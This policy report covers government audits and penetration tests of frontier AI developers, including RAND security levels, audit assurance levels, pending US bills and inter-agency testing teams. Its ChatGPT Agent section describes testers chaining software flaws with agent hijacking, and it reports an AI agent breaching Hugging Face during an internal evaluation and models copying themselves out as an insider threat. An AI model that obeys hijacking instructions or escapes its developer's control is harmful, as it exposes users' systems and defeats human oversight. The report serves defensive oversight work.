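# How governments can audit and penetration-test frontier AI developers

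## What government audits of AI developers are for

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models that are among the most capable in existence. In a government audit, officials or outside experts working under official rules check whether the company's models and computer systems are as safe as it claims. Other high-risk sectors already undergo similar inspections. Audits and tests let governments verify that organisations comply with security requirements. RAND, a US non-profit research organisation, studied how governments get nuclear, chemical and health-care organisations to adopt security standards. It concluded that a working regime needs a way to verify compliance, along with leadership and institutional capacity, security requirements, and means of enforcement.

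AI companies face limited outside scrutiny. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most outside assessments rely on public information and products that anyone can use. When a developer gives assessors more access, it usually does so under a private contract and can influence the timing, the scope and what they publish. The paper argues that publishing more information would not solve this, because companies have good reason to keep many of the relevant details secret and because interpreting them takes expertise.

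Developer D, an invented company, will serve as the worked example. It employs 4,000 people and buys software from 150 outside suppliers. It keeps its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, in three data centres, two of which belong to a cloud supplier. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. Developer D plans to release a new model in 90 days.

### Audit, evaluation, penetration test and red team

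Suppose an AI developer tells a minister that nobody can steal its model weights. The minister's officials can check this claim in several ways, and their choice of method matters a good deal.

In an audit, someone independent of the people being examined checks a developer's claims, systems and practices against a stated standard. Brundage and colleagues add that auditors need deep access to non-public information. At Developer D, the auditors would ask for a list of every copy of the weights, find out who can read each copy, go through the access logs and interview staff. They might well discover that a research group left a spare copy on a badly protected server, which alone would disprove the claim. They could not establish whether a skilled intruder would get past the existing controls. Brundage and colleagues also warn that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks,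 since AI companies change their systems constantly.

A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into an organisation's systems or premises to find weaknesses before an attacker does. (A threat-led penetration test is run on live systems and modelled on the methods of attackers known to threaten that organisation.) If the testers reach Developer D's weights, they disprove the claim that nobody can. If they fail, officials learn that these testers did not get in with the time and rules they were given, which is useful but far from proof that nobody can.

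An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do, or how well its safeguards hold. It shows almost nothing directly about how easily the model could be stolen, since a model may pass every evaluation while its weights are stored on an unsecured server. Officials can, however, use evaluations to judge how much a theft would matter. If a new model can plan and carry out a serious cyberattack, its weights need far stronger protection than those of a model that cannot.

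The phrase "red team" causes the most trouble because it means the people who play the attacker in a test, whatever their target. Security specialists use it for people who try to break into a network or a building. AI companies also use it for people who write hostile prompts to coax harmful answers out of a model. When Developer D reports that a red team spent a month on its new model and found nothing serious, the minister should ask what the team attacked, because a month of hostile prompts is no evidence that the data centres are secure.

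So officials need both an audit and a penetration test to check the claim about theft. The testers learn from the audit where all the copies of the model are, and then find out whether the controls that the auditors confirmed would stop an attacker.

### What a government may want to know

Besides theft, a government may want to know whether a model has dangerous capabilities, whether its safeguards hold, and whether the developer controls the AI agents it runs internally.

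Theft comes up so often because a thief needs little else to use a stolen model. RAND (2024) pointed out in its report on securing model weights that someone who holds the weights can use the model without restrictions or monitoring. The thief also needs only the model's architecture, which is harder to keep secret, and enough computing power to run it. RAND put the running cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), compared with a reported $78 million to train GPT-4.

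A developer also has secrets besides its model weights, such as techniques that make training cheaper. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) notes that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Theft of such techniques could give a rival years of progress. These techniques are harder to guard than weights because a researcher can reveal one in a short conversation.

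Evaluations test whether a model has dangerous capabilities, such as finding and exploiting software flaws or helping someone make a biological weapon. A bad result does not necessarily mean that the public is in danger, because the version on sale may refuse such requests. Whether it refuses, even when a determined user tries to trick it, depends on its safeguards, which are the training, filters and monitoring that stop a model from helping with or doing harm. Officials have to test the safeguards separately, by attacking them. Safeguards protect only the copy that the developer runs, because a thief can run a stolen copy without the filters and monitoring.

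The newest concern is control of internal AI agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks on a computer with little supervision. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-source AI. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the breach began inside an internal evaluation and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. An inspection that started only when the company was ready to sell the model would have come too late. Brundage and colleagues had argued in January that audits should cover internal use for much the same reason, since a model can cause harm even if no customer ever uses it.

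Their own list of risks is different and covers deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the system, information security, and social harms such as addiction to AI. A government may have good reason to investigate addiction too, but a penetration test will not help it do so.

The four matters affect one another, and a good result on one cannot make up for a bad result on another. Strong safeguards do little good if the weights leak. An agent that can read the weights has the access of a trusted employee, and if it slips out of control, it poses the same threat as a disloyal one. Developer D's new model already has weights that could be stolen, and agents built on it may already be at work inside the company, so both risks exist before day 90. Officials will still be tempted to spend all their effort on evaluating the model because of its release date.

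### RAND's security levels

Another problem with the claim "Nobody can steal our weights" is that it doesn't specify an attacker. Security that stops an amateur hacker may not stop an intelligence service. The 2024 RAND report therefore defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each matched to a class of attack that RAND labelled OC1 to OC5 (for "operational capacity"). The sizes below are upper limits for each class.

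| Level | Attack it should stop | Size of the operation | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | One person with limited skill, several days, $1,000 | Hobbyists; hackers who try every door at random |
| SL2 | Professional but opportunistic attempts | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 | Individual professional hackers; skilled groups on low-priority jobs |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; or an insider with fewer resources but real access | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
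| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-level attackers | 100 people, one year, $10 million, plus state resources such as intercepted communications | State-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, $1 billion | The few operations that the strongest states care about most |

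RAND built the scale from interviews with 32 experts and a list of 38 ways to steal weights, which range from guessing passwords and bribing staff to armed break-ins. The experts rated how feasible each attack was for each class of attacker. RAND then placed each countermeasure at the lowest level where the matching attack became feasible, and adjusted these placements in further rounds with the experts. The levels are cumulative, so a company at SL3 also meets all the requirements of SL1 and SL2.

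Testing requirements get stricter at higher security levels. SL2 requires outside reviews. At SL3, a company needs continuous penetration testing, including of its buildings, and a well-funded, elite outside team that has access to the design and code and also simulates insider attacks. SL4 adds repeated manual and automated attempts to extract the weights. At SL5, the company must also search for unreported software flaws.

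Developer D can now claim that its weights are at SL3, and someone could check that claim. RAND defines a system at SL1 to SL4 as one that can "likely thwart" the attacks in question. Its definition of SL5 is weaker, requiring only that one "could plausibly" claim to stop most of them. The experts were also rating the chance that a single operation succeeds, and attackers can try again. If each of 20 independent attempts has a 5% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. RAND estimates that the leading states can each run operations of the SL4 class more than 100 times a year, though not all against one company.

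The scale also shows how much a failed break-in proves about a developer's security. Suppose officials send eight testers to Developer D for six weeks, which is 12 person-months of work. The attacker that defines SL4 has 1,200 person-months. If the testers fail to break in, that is some evidence that Developer D meets SL2, a little that it meets SL3, and almost none that it meets SL4. Officials can narrow the gap between the testers and the SL4 attacker by giving the testers access such as the source code or an employee's login, so that they don't spend their six weeks finding what a patient attacker would learn in a year.

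RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not then possible and that reaching it would probably take help from national security agencies. If so, the original claim to the minister was false before anyone tested it. The experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require but disagreed sharply about the higher levels. Some believed that the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others believed that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights, and some wanted the number in the low tens, which at Developer D would mean fewer than one employee in a hundred. Officials should therefore treat an SL4 or SL5 rating as a contested expert judgement, not a measurement.

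The levels are not an official standard either, and RAND says its lists of measures are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. This is a problem for auditors, who need a standard to audit against. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders from industry, government and civil society what AI security most needs. Protocols for auditing AI companies ranked seventh for importance, and specifications for top-tier red-teaming ranked second for cost-effectiveness. The paper discloses that three of its authors work for Irregular, which sells audits and red-teaming, and RAND had independent reviewers look for bias. The rankings are some evidence that practitioners think the standards are unfinished, and weaker evidence of how urgent it is to finish them.

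RAND extended the 2024 scale in July 2026. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept the five classes of attacker, renamed the original levels WSL1 to WSL5 (W for weights), and added a parallel set, ISL1 to ISL5, for a developer's secret techniques. A company that thinks its weights are the likelier target may aim for different levels on the two scales, such as WSL4 and ISL2. Here, "SL" without a prefix keeps its 2024 meaning.

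A separate group is trying to turn the top level into something a company could build. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft, published in March for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit body with members from AI companies, data-centre operators and government. The aim is to make SL5 achievable by 2028 or 2029, so the draft concentrates on what takes years to prepare, such as buildings and hardware. It classes an AI model that tries to sabotage research or copy itself out of the company as a form of insider threat. It does not yet include measures specific to that threat, although many defences against spies would also help.

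### Who tests, and under what law, in December 2026

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the US Commerce Department's testing body for AI models. It was called the AI Safety Institute until the Trump administration renamed it. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, CAISI can test models before and after release under agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and older ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. The National Security Agency (NSA) is the US electronic intelligence service and also protects the government's most sensitive systems. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps defend civilian federal networks and critical infrastructure such as water systems.

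The UK AI Security Institute is the British government's body for testing frontier models. It builds its own tests, including a cyber range (a mock network for practising attacks) that a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved, according to Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape*. Under the EU's AI Act, the EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the companies that make general-purpose AI models.

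In the United States, government testing is formally voluntary. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 invites developers to submit certain models for review before release, and MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* notes that the order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that the AI safety accord six technology chiefs signed with President Trump in September is also voluntary.

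Government oversight looks less voluntary in practice than the texts suggest. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) treats the current approach as, in effect, approval before release. It also reports that the White House's "SI Force" has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. A company in Developer D's position would be unwise to assume that the government will drop the matter if it declines.

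The European Union has legal powers over these companies. Congress has not yet created any, but several bills are pending, and some would let the government block a release. Democrats take control of both houses in January, and according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), it is still unclear what form the party's effort on AI will take. Developer D's 90 days run into the new session, so the rules could change after officials ask to see its model but before the model goes on sale.

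## Choosing between government staff and private auditors

Officials who want to inspect Developer D first have to decide who will do the work. Government staff could do all of it. Private auditors could do it instead, with officials writing the rules and licensing the firms. Or the government could split the work by subject, with its own staff handling whatever depends on secret intelligence and private auditors handling the rest.

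| | Government staff | Private auditors under public rules | Work split by subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Best on spies and weapons | Best on AI models and company software | Both, if the teams share what they learn |
| Pay and hiring | Civil-service salaries, slow recruitment | Market salaries, which raise the price of an audit | Government needs fewer recruits |
| Clearances | Many staff already hold them | Most staff would need them | Only some private staff need them |
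| Conflicts of interest | Political pressure | The wish to be hired again | Both, though each team can check the other |
| Speed | Fast where a team already exists | Slow until there are enough firms | Time lost in handovers |
| Concentration of power | High, especially if the testers also decide on release | Lower, unless a few firms dominate | Lower, but with a risk of gaps between teams |

The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a US think tank, commented on a framework that assumed a new market of private assessors. It pointed out that there are only about five frontier labs, so a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent. If each lab needed a standing team of 20, the country would need about 100 auditors.

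Congress could easily pay for 100 people, but recruiting them would be harder because AI companies compete for them and pay far more than the civil service. MeriTalk reports that a Senate spending proposal includes more than $60 million to fill critical posts at CISA. A House bill, the BRIDGE AI Act, would start a pilot programme there to recruit AI specialists from companies and universities, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents*. Neither proposal is law, and CISA's main job is defending networks, so these recruits might never inspect an AI developer.

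Government staff don't depend on fees from the companies they audit, but their superiors may have other reasons to treat a company leniently or harshly. Lau and colleagues describe a dispute at the Commerce Department, which runs CAISI. Its agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a major customer of the chipmaker Nvidia, for suspected smuggling. After Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents, the case went to the Justice Department. House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with the Commerce Secretary's family influenced his decisions. The department says it followed proper procedure. Whatever the inquiry finds, a department under such suspicion would struggle to convince the public that it had judged an AI developer impartially.

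A government that did all the testing would also gain considerable power over the industry, since its staff would see every developer's secrets and could delay one company's review while hurrying another's. Private auditing spreads that power among more organizations but has its own dangers. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a US civil-liberties group, warned in September about capture, in which overseers come to serve the industry they oversee. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) reports that the group also fears "regulatory moats", or rules that protect big companies from smaller competitors.

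### The argument for mainly private auditing

Brundage and colleagues want private organisations, both commercial and non-profit, to do most of the auditing. They argue that independent experts can study a company's confidential material and publish conclusions that outsiders can trust without taking the company's word. They also don't want the public to depend entirely on the government's technical skill, staffing and ability to react quickly. The Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, makes a similar argument about expertise and capacity in its defence of the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that would license private auditors.

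Private auditors would still answer to a public authority. Brundage and colleagues describe an "auditor of auditors" for AI, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the non-profit that supervises the firms that audit US companies' accounts. It would need the government's final approval for its standards and could revoke a bad auditor's accreditation. Auditors would have to disclose their financial ties to developers, and people moving between an audit firm and a developer would have to wait a set period first. Standard terms of engagement would make it harder for a developer to shop around for a lenient auditor.

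Many contributors to the paper work for organisations that might carry out such audits or profit from them. These organisations include METR and Apollo Research, which evaluate AI models, and UL Solutions, which tests and certifies products. The contributors know the work well, but officials should want other evidence that private firms would audit honestly. The paper itself warns that audits could turn into box-ticking and that the supply of auditors has to grow quickly without losing quality.

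### Assurance levels AAL-1 to AAL-4

Two audits of the same company can deserve very different amounts of trust, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that grade how much confidence an audit can support. The Developer D examples below are illustrations.

- **AAL-1** is the best of current practice. The auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can speak mainly about one particular system. They might test Developer D's new model but accept the company's list of where it keeps the weights.
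- **AAL-2** requires more access to non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a broader look at risks across the company. The auditors would search Developer D's servers for copies missing from the list.
- **AAL-3** goes further in the same direction, so the auditors take even less on trust. They might check the company's records of computing use against readings from the hardware, to look for training runs that nobody mentioned.
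- **AAL-4** is strong enough for the auditors to rule out any significant deception by the company. They could say with confidence that Developer D's managers had not hidden a copy of the weights.

The paper recommends AAL-1 as a starting point for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. It describes AAL-3 and AAL-4 as not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

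A company can have a high AAL and still be insecure. For example, an AAL-2 audit could establish quite firmly that Developer D's weights are protected only to SL1, RAND's lowest security level.

Nobody can yet perform an AAL-4 audit, so even a good private auditor may miss a deliberate lie. This is a reason to keep government investigators involved, because with the right legal powers they can compel testimony and prosecute people who lie to them. A private auditor can only report that it did not get what it asked for.

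### Whether outside testers lack capacity and clearances

Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, said on 17 November that outside organisations are useful to developers but lack both the capacity and the security clearances to take over the government's reviews, according to MeriTalk. His bill, the American AI Security Act, would have the NSA review models before release.

He is probably right about capacity for now. The strongest supporters of private auditing agree that there are too few auditors, and the FRONTIER Act allows for a shortage. A developer would not have to hire a licensed verifier until the government had licensed one "with capacity to accept an engagement". The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would also report each year on whether there were enough verifiers.

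But the government is short of people too. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a LessWrong post by a critic of the bill, predicts that the office that licenses the verifiers will be "unprepared" and "underpowered". This is one writer's forecast about an office that doesn't exist yet, but it points to a weakness in the case for private auditing, because officials need to understand the work fairly well to tell a good auditor from a bad one.

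Gottheimer's point about clearances holds for only part of the work. For example, under the executive order of June 2026, the NSA decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model" by comparing its cyber capability with a classified threshold. Testers without clearances cannot know whether a model exceeds that threshold, or see what intelligence agencies know about how foreign spies break into companies.

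However, most of an audit involves no state secrets. Access logs, staff interviews and backup copies contain the company's secrets, which a contract can protect. The government can also give private staff security clearances, as it does at defence contractors, although this often takes months. Gottheimer's objections are good reasons to keep the classified tests in government, but they don't show that civil servants must read Developer D's access logs.

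### Who picks, pays and removes the auditor

Auditors who depend on a developer for their income have a reason to please it. A law that requires an independent audit therefore needs rules on who hires the auditor and who can dismiss them.

The fullest US proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in the House in July 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and creates two auditing roles. A compliance auditor checks whether a developer follows its own published safety framework. An independent verification organisation (IVO) judges whether that framework and the company's practices are good enough. The bill's test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

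A company can follow a weak framework perfectly, so the independent verification organization (IVO) has the more demanding job. The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for the frameworks, which would limit how weak they could be.

| | Compliance auditor | IVO |
|---|---|---|
| Which developers need one | Those with revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over three years | Those with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years |
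| How often it reports | Every year | At least every six months |
| Who picks it | The developer | The developer, from licensed organisations |
| Who pays | The developer may pay, but the fee cannot depend on the result | Section 5 does not say; Commerce must write rules on funding and conflicts of interest |
| Who accredits it | Nobody, though it must have demonstrated competence | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
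| Who can remove it | No rule on dismissal by the developer | The Under Secretary can revoke its licence; no rule on dismissal by the developer |

The ban on fees that depend on the result deals with the crudest form of bribery, but it does little to stop auditors from being lenient to win repeat business. If Developer D hires a strict auditor this year, it can hire a milder one next year. The bill at least bars a developer and its compliance auditor from having a financial interest in each other. For IVOs, it leaves the details of independence to later regulations. An opinion columnist in Accounting Today, who assumes that developers would pay IVOs directly, calls the arrangement an improvement but wants much stronger independence than the bill requires.

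Other clauses give an IVO reasons to be strict. It must send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so Developer D could not suppress an unfavourable report by dismissing the IVO that wrote it. An IVO would also lose its licence if the models it verified proved unacceptably risky, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make.

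However, the bill shields licensed IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophes, except where wilful misconduct causes death or serious injury. Few firms might accept the work without this protection, but it leaves the threat of losing a licence as nearly the only means of disciplining them.

That threat is only as credible as the office that would carry it out. The Commerce Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary, so political pressure on the department could reach the auditors through their licences. The bill charges developers a registration fee, but the fee covers only the cost of the register, not of supervising IVOs.

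In September OpenAI backed parts of the bill, the first time it had supported a federal requirement for third-party audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Trahan has since begun to rewrite the bill. The July text would stop states from adding their own audit duties, but her 19 November outline would let more protective state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

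Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that the new version would also require audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte has not endorsed the changes. Neither account mentions any change in who picks or pays the auditor. The bill will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it, so its supporters will probably have to reintroduce it.

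Illinois will require annual independent compliance audits from 2028, according to the lawyer Jonathan Tam in *United States*. The July text aimed to override the Illinois law, SB 315, among others, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). But under the November outline, Illinois could keep its audits if they protected the public better than the federal ones. Developer D might then need one audit for Illinois and another for the federal government.

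California legislators have proposed other ways to vet private auditors. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models. AB 1405, also from 2025, would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency, which would also take complaints about them. Enrolment is the weaker safeguard because a public list of auditors helps trace a bad one but provides little evidence of whether the others are competent.

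The Associated Press reported that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the voluntary September agreement, also calls for an external auditor. A company that signed it could choose a lenient auditor or dismiss a strict one without breaking the law. The government has informal leverage, mainly the SI Force's 31 December deadline and whatever the White House might do to a company that ignores it.

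### A division of work for Developer D

None of the pending bills will settle the choice of auditor before Developer D releases its model in 90 days. If Congress passed the July text on 1 March 2027, the Commerce Department would have until late August to write the licensing rules. If Developer D is big enough to need an IVO, it would have a year from the first suitable licence to hire one, so its deadline could fall well into 2028. For this release, officials need an arrangement that the company will accept voluntarily, and splitting the work between government staff and private auditors is the most practical one.

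Government staff should test whether the model can carry out serious cyberattacks or help someone build a weapon. They can compare the results with classified thresholds, and CAISI already has people who do this kind of testing. The June order provides for up to 30 days of government access before the developer shares the model with other trusted partners. If Developer D hands over the model on day 1, it will have about 60 days left to act on the results.

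A private firm should attack the model's safeguards. This takes many hours from people who keep up with the latest tricks for getting forbidden answers out of a model, and most of it requires no security clearance. Government staff can run the few tests that involve classified information about weapons.

Another private firm should audit the company's records at AAL-2. It would trace the copies of the weights, read the access logs, interview staff and check a sample of the 150 software suppliers. This is too much work for a small government team, and the White House already expects developers to hire an external auditor by 31 December. An auditor that hopes to be rehired may be lenient, so officials should ask Developer D to choose from a list they have approved, pay the whole fee in advance into a neutral account, and dismiss the auditor only with their consent. Officials cannot currently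 force the company to accept these terms.

Private testers with security clearances should carry out the penetration test, under the direction of officials who know how foreign intelligence services operate. Private firms routinely do this work, but they may not know what the strongest attackers are doing now. If too few private testers have clearances, a federally funded research centre could supply some of the team.

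Officials should also repeat a sample of the private firms' checks, chosen without warning, because an auditor is less likely to overlook a problem that someone else may find later. The staff who run the government's tests should not also decide how to respond to the results. Otherwise they would be judging their own work as well as Developer D.

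## Building a team from several agencies

The government's share of the work at Developer D requires several kinds of specialist, and no single US agency has them all. The NSA studies how foreign intelligence services break into networks, CAISI tests AI models, and the Energy Department's laboratories employ weapons experts. Officials must borrow people from each, and they should settle who leads and who pays before anyone arrives at the company.

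### The ChatGPT Agent tests

ChatGPT Agent is an OpenAI product that can use websites and other software on a person's behalf. In 2025 CAISI looked for security flaws in it, while the UK AI Security Institute tried to get past its safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes both efforts.

CAISI's team combined cybersecurity specialists with specialists in AI agent security. OpenAI gave them early access to learn how the system worked, and they later attacked the released version. They found two previously unreported software flaws. At first they thought both were useless to an attacker because of the product's other protections. Then they got past those protections by combining the flaws with agent hijacking, which means tricking an AI agent into following an attacker's instructions.

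The combined attack worked about half the time. A skilled attacker could have taken remote control of the computer systems the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites they had logged into. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

Without AI specialists, the cybersecurity specialists might well have judged the two flaws harmless. The AI specialists could have shown on their own that the agent was easy to mislead, but they might never have found the flaws that made misleading it so damaging.

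The British team included both experts in attacking AI models and experts in biosecurity, since someone who knows biology has to judge whether an answer would help a person make a weapon. The team began work in May 2025 and met OpenAI's staff roughly once a week until August. OpenAI let the team test both unreleased versions of its safeguards and models with some guardrails removed. The team reported more than a dozen weaknesses. Some were in the AI systems that monitor for dangerous requests, and others were ordinary configuration mistakes that let harmful content through unchecked.

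This evidence is limited because OpenAI chose what to publish about its own product, and its account does not compare the mixed teams with teams from a single field. OpenAI's system for banning suspicious accounts was also switched off for the British testers, so a real attacker would have struggled to find some of the same weaknesses. But Anthropic had a similar experience. According to CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments*, testers from the two governments found a way round Anthropic's safeguards so serious that the company rebuilt the safeguards' whole architecture.

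Both teams examined products, not the companies that make them. To find out whether a thief could reach Developer D's weights, officials also need people who can break into corporate networks and people who can audit records.

### Who does what under Executive Order 14409

In June 2026, President Trump signed an order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), that divides the government's work on models with advanced cyber capabilities among several agencies. The table lists the roles set out in section 3 of the order. NIST is the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the part of the Commerce Department that contains CAISI.

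| Task | Who does it | Whom they must consult |
|---|---|---|
| Design a classified benchmark of cyber capability | The Treasury; the Department of War, through the NSA; Homeland Security, through CISA | The National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, and Commerce, through NIST |
| Decide what counts as a covered frontier model | The director of the NSA | The National Cyber Director, the science adviser, the director of CISA and others from the Department of War |
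| Design the voluntary framework for access to models | The same three departments, with AI developers | The same officials as for the benchmark |
| Choose the "trusted partners" that get a model early | The government and the developer together | The order names nobody |

NIST, which has the government's most experienced AI testers, is included in the first consultation, on how to build the benchmark, but not in the second, on whether a particular model exceeds the threshold. The NSA's director may still ask NIST about a particular model but is not required to.

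The order assigns no one to settle disagreements among the three departments that design the benchmark. If the Treasury wanted a lower threshold to protect banks and the Department of War wanted a higher one, they would have to reach agreement themselves or take the dispute to the White House. The order also provides no money.

Section 3 covers only cyber capability. If Developer D's model could help someone make a biological weapon, officials would have to rely on CAISI's separate agreements with developers and on whatever help other agencies offered.

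The three departments had 60 days, until about 1 August, to complete this work. By late August the NSA had taken a leading part in the new testing programme, according to *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The agency's deputy director did not say which companies were participating. Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New 'Super Intelligence Force' On AI* relays a Washington Post report that other intelligence agencies have also sought a greater role in evaluating advanced models.

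### Research centres as a check on the NSA

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan (Iris) Liu objects that the order has the NSA's director both set the standard and decide whether a model meets it. She argues that no outside body with the right expertise can catch a mistake, which weakens the credibility of the whole framework.

The NSA designs the benchmark with the Treasury and CISA, but the NSA's director has the final decision and the benchmark is classified, so Liu's objection largely holds. If the NSA's testers set up Developer D's model badly and it scored far below its real ability, the company would have little reason to complain about a result that spared it further review, and nobody else would see the test.

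The present arrangement has two advantages. The people who built a test usually know best how to run it, and sharing a classified threshold with fewer organisations lowers the risk of a leak. These advantages don't resolve the concern about undetected mistakes, but they are reasons to keep any second assessor small and security-cleared.

Liu's remedy is to bring in federally funded research and development centres. These are non-profit laboratories that do long-term research for a sponsoring agency. She names four:

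- the National Security Engineering Center, run by MITRE
- the Center for Communications and Computing, at the Institute for Defense Analyses
- Lincoln Laboratory, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology
- the Software Engineering Institute, at Carnegie Mellon University

The Defense Department would appoint qualified centres as third-party assessors of frontier models. Federal agencies would keep the final decision, as they do in FedRAMP, the programme through which the government approves cloud services for its own use. The centres do not depend on money from AI developers because their agreements with sponsors restrict outside work.

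Liu accepts that another assessor would take time and resources, but she thinks this is manageable because the centres already have Defense Department contracts, secure buildings and technical staff. She doesn't estimate how many days or dollars it would take. The time may matter more than the money, because the government has 30 days with a model. If a centre needed ten of them to repeat the NSA's measurements, the NSA would have to finish in 20 or the two teams would have to work at the same time.

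A bigger weakness is that the proposed assessors would be independent of the developers but much less independent of the NSA. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would appoint the assessors and already funds them. Liu counts their working relationships with the agencies behind the benchmark as an advantage, and these would speed up the work. But one of the Energy Department's national laboratories might be better at catching the NSA's mistakes. Most of these laboratories are also federally funded research centres, but they answer to a different department.

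### What the agencies can spare

CAISI is small for the amount of work it has. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, puts CAISI's current funding at about $15 million a year. Congress appropriated $10 million for fiscal 2026, and CAISI also has a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years. The appropriation was about half a percent of the $1.85 billion Congress gave NIST as a whole, according to figures in the *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), in which members of Congress asked for NIST's AI work to get priority.

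IFP estimates that a CAISI post costs about $350,000 a year, including overheads such as office space. It adds 10% for other running costs, then another 18% of the new total for contractors and computing power. The last column of the table is this report's own estimate, based on those figures, of how many people each budget would pay for.

| Budget for CAISI | Amount per year | Posts it could fund |
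|---|---|---|
| Current funding | About $15 million | About 33 |
| White House request for fiscal 2027 | $27 million | About 59 |
| IFP's "limited" version | $26 million | About 57 |
| IFP's "equipped" version | $84 million | About 185 |

IFP's limited version would run basic evaluations on new models. The equipped version would do everything the administration's 2025 AI Action Plan assigns to CAISI. IFP is arguing for a bigger budget, so a sceptic could question its list of tasks. Its comparison with Britain is harder to dismiss. If the United States spent the same share of its government budget on AI testing as the United Kingdom does, CAISI would have $850 million a year.

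The agencies that might lend people to CAISI have been losing staff. CyberScoop reports that NIST has shed more than 700 positions since Trump took office, and that its Information Technology Laboratory, the obvious place to look for help, lost about 89 people in a year and now has 289. CISA had nearly 1,000 fewer staff this spring than in January 2025, according to MeriTalk, and the White House proposed cutting its budget by another $707 million. The Senate proposal would fill critical posts at CISA, but until Congress settles CISA's budget and staffing, managers there have good reason to refuse to lend their best penetration testers.

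CAISI's predecessor, the AI Safety Institute, nearly lost much of its workforce in February 2025. NIST's probationary employees, mostly people recently hired or promoted, were expecting dismissal, and Axios' *NIST prepares to cut AI Safety Institute, CHIPS staff* (2025) reported that the cuts would gut the institute. A young testing body is especially exposed to such cuts because so many of its staff are new.

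### Three ways to organise a joint team

Officials could put one agency in charge and have the others lend it staff. They could also set up a permanent task force that each agency contributes to, or ask Congress to create an independent body with its own employees.

| | One lead agency with seconded staff | Standing joint task force | New independent body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who settles disputes | The head of the lead agency | The chair by persuasion, then the White House | The body's own director or board |
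| Who pays | The home agency or the lead agency, depending on the agreement | Each member pays for its own part | Congress, or fees from developers |
| What happens if an agency withdraws its people | The team loses those skills but keeps its leader and its plan | The task force continues with a gap in that subject | It keeps its own employees but may lose classified information |

#### One lead agency

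Federal agencies can already borrow staff and buy each other's services. An agency can lend an employee to another agency and keep paying their salary, an arrangement called a non-reimbursable detail. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, CAISI can borrow people from universities and certain other non-federal organisations. The Economy Act lets one agency buy services from another, so the Department of Homeland Security could, for example, pay CAISI to run a test.

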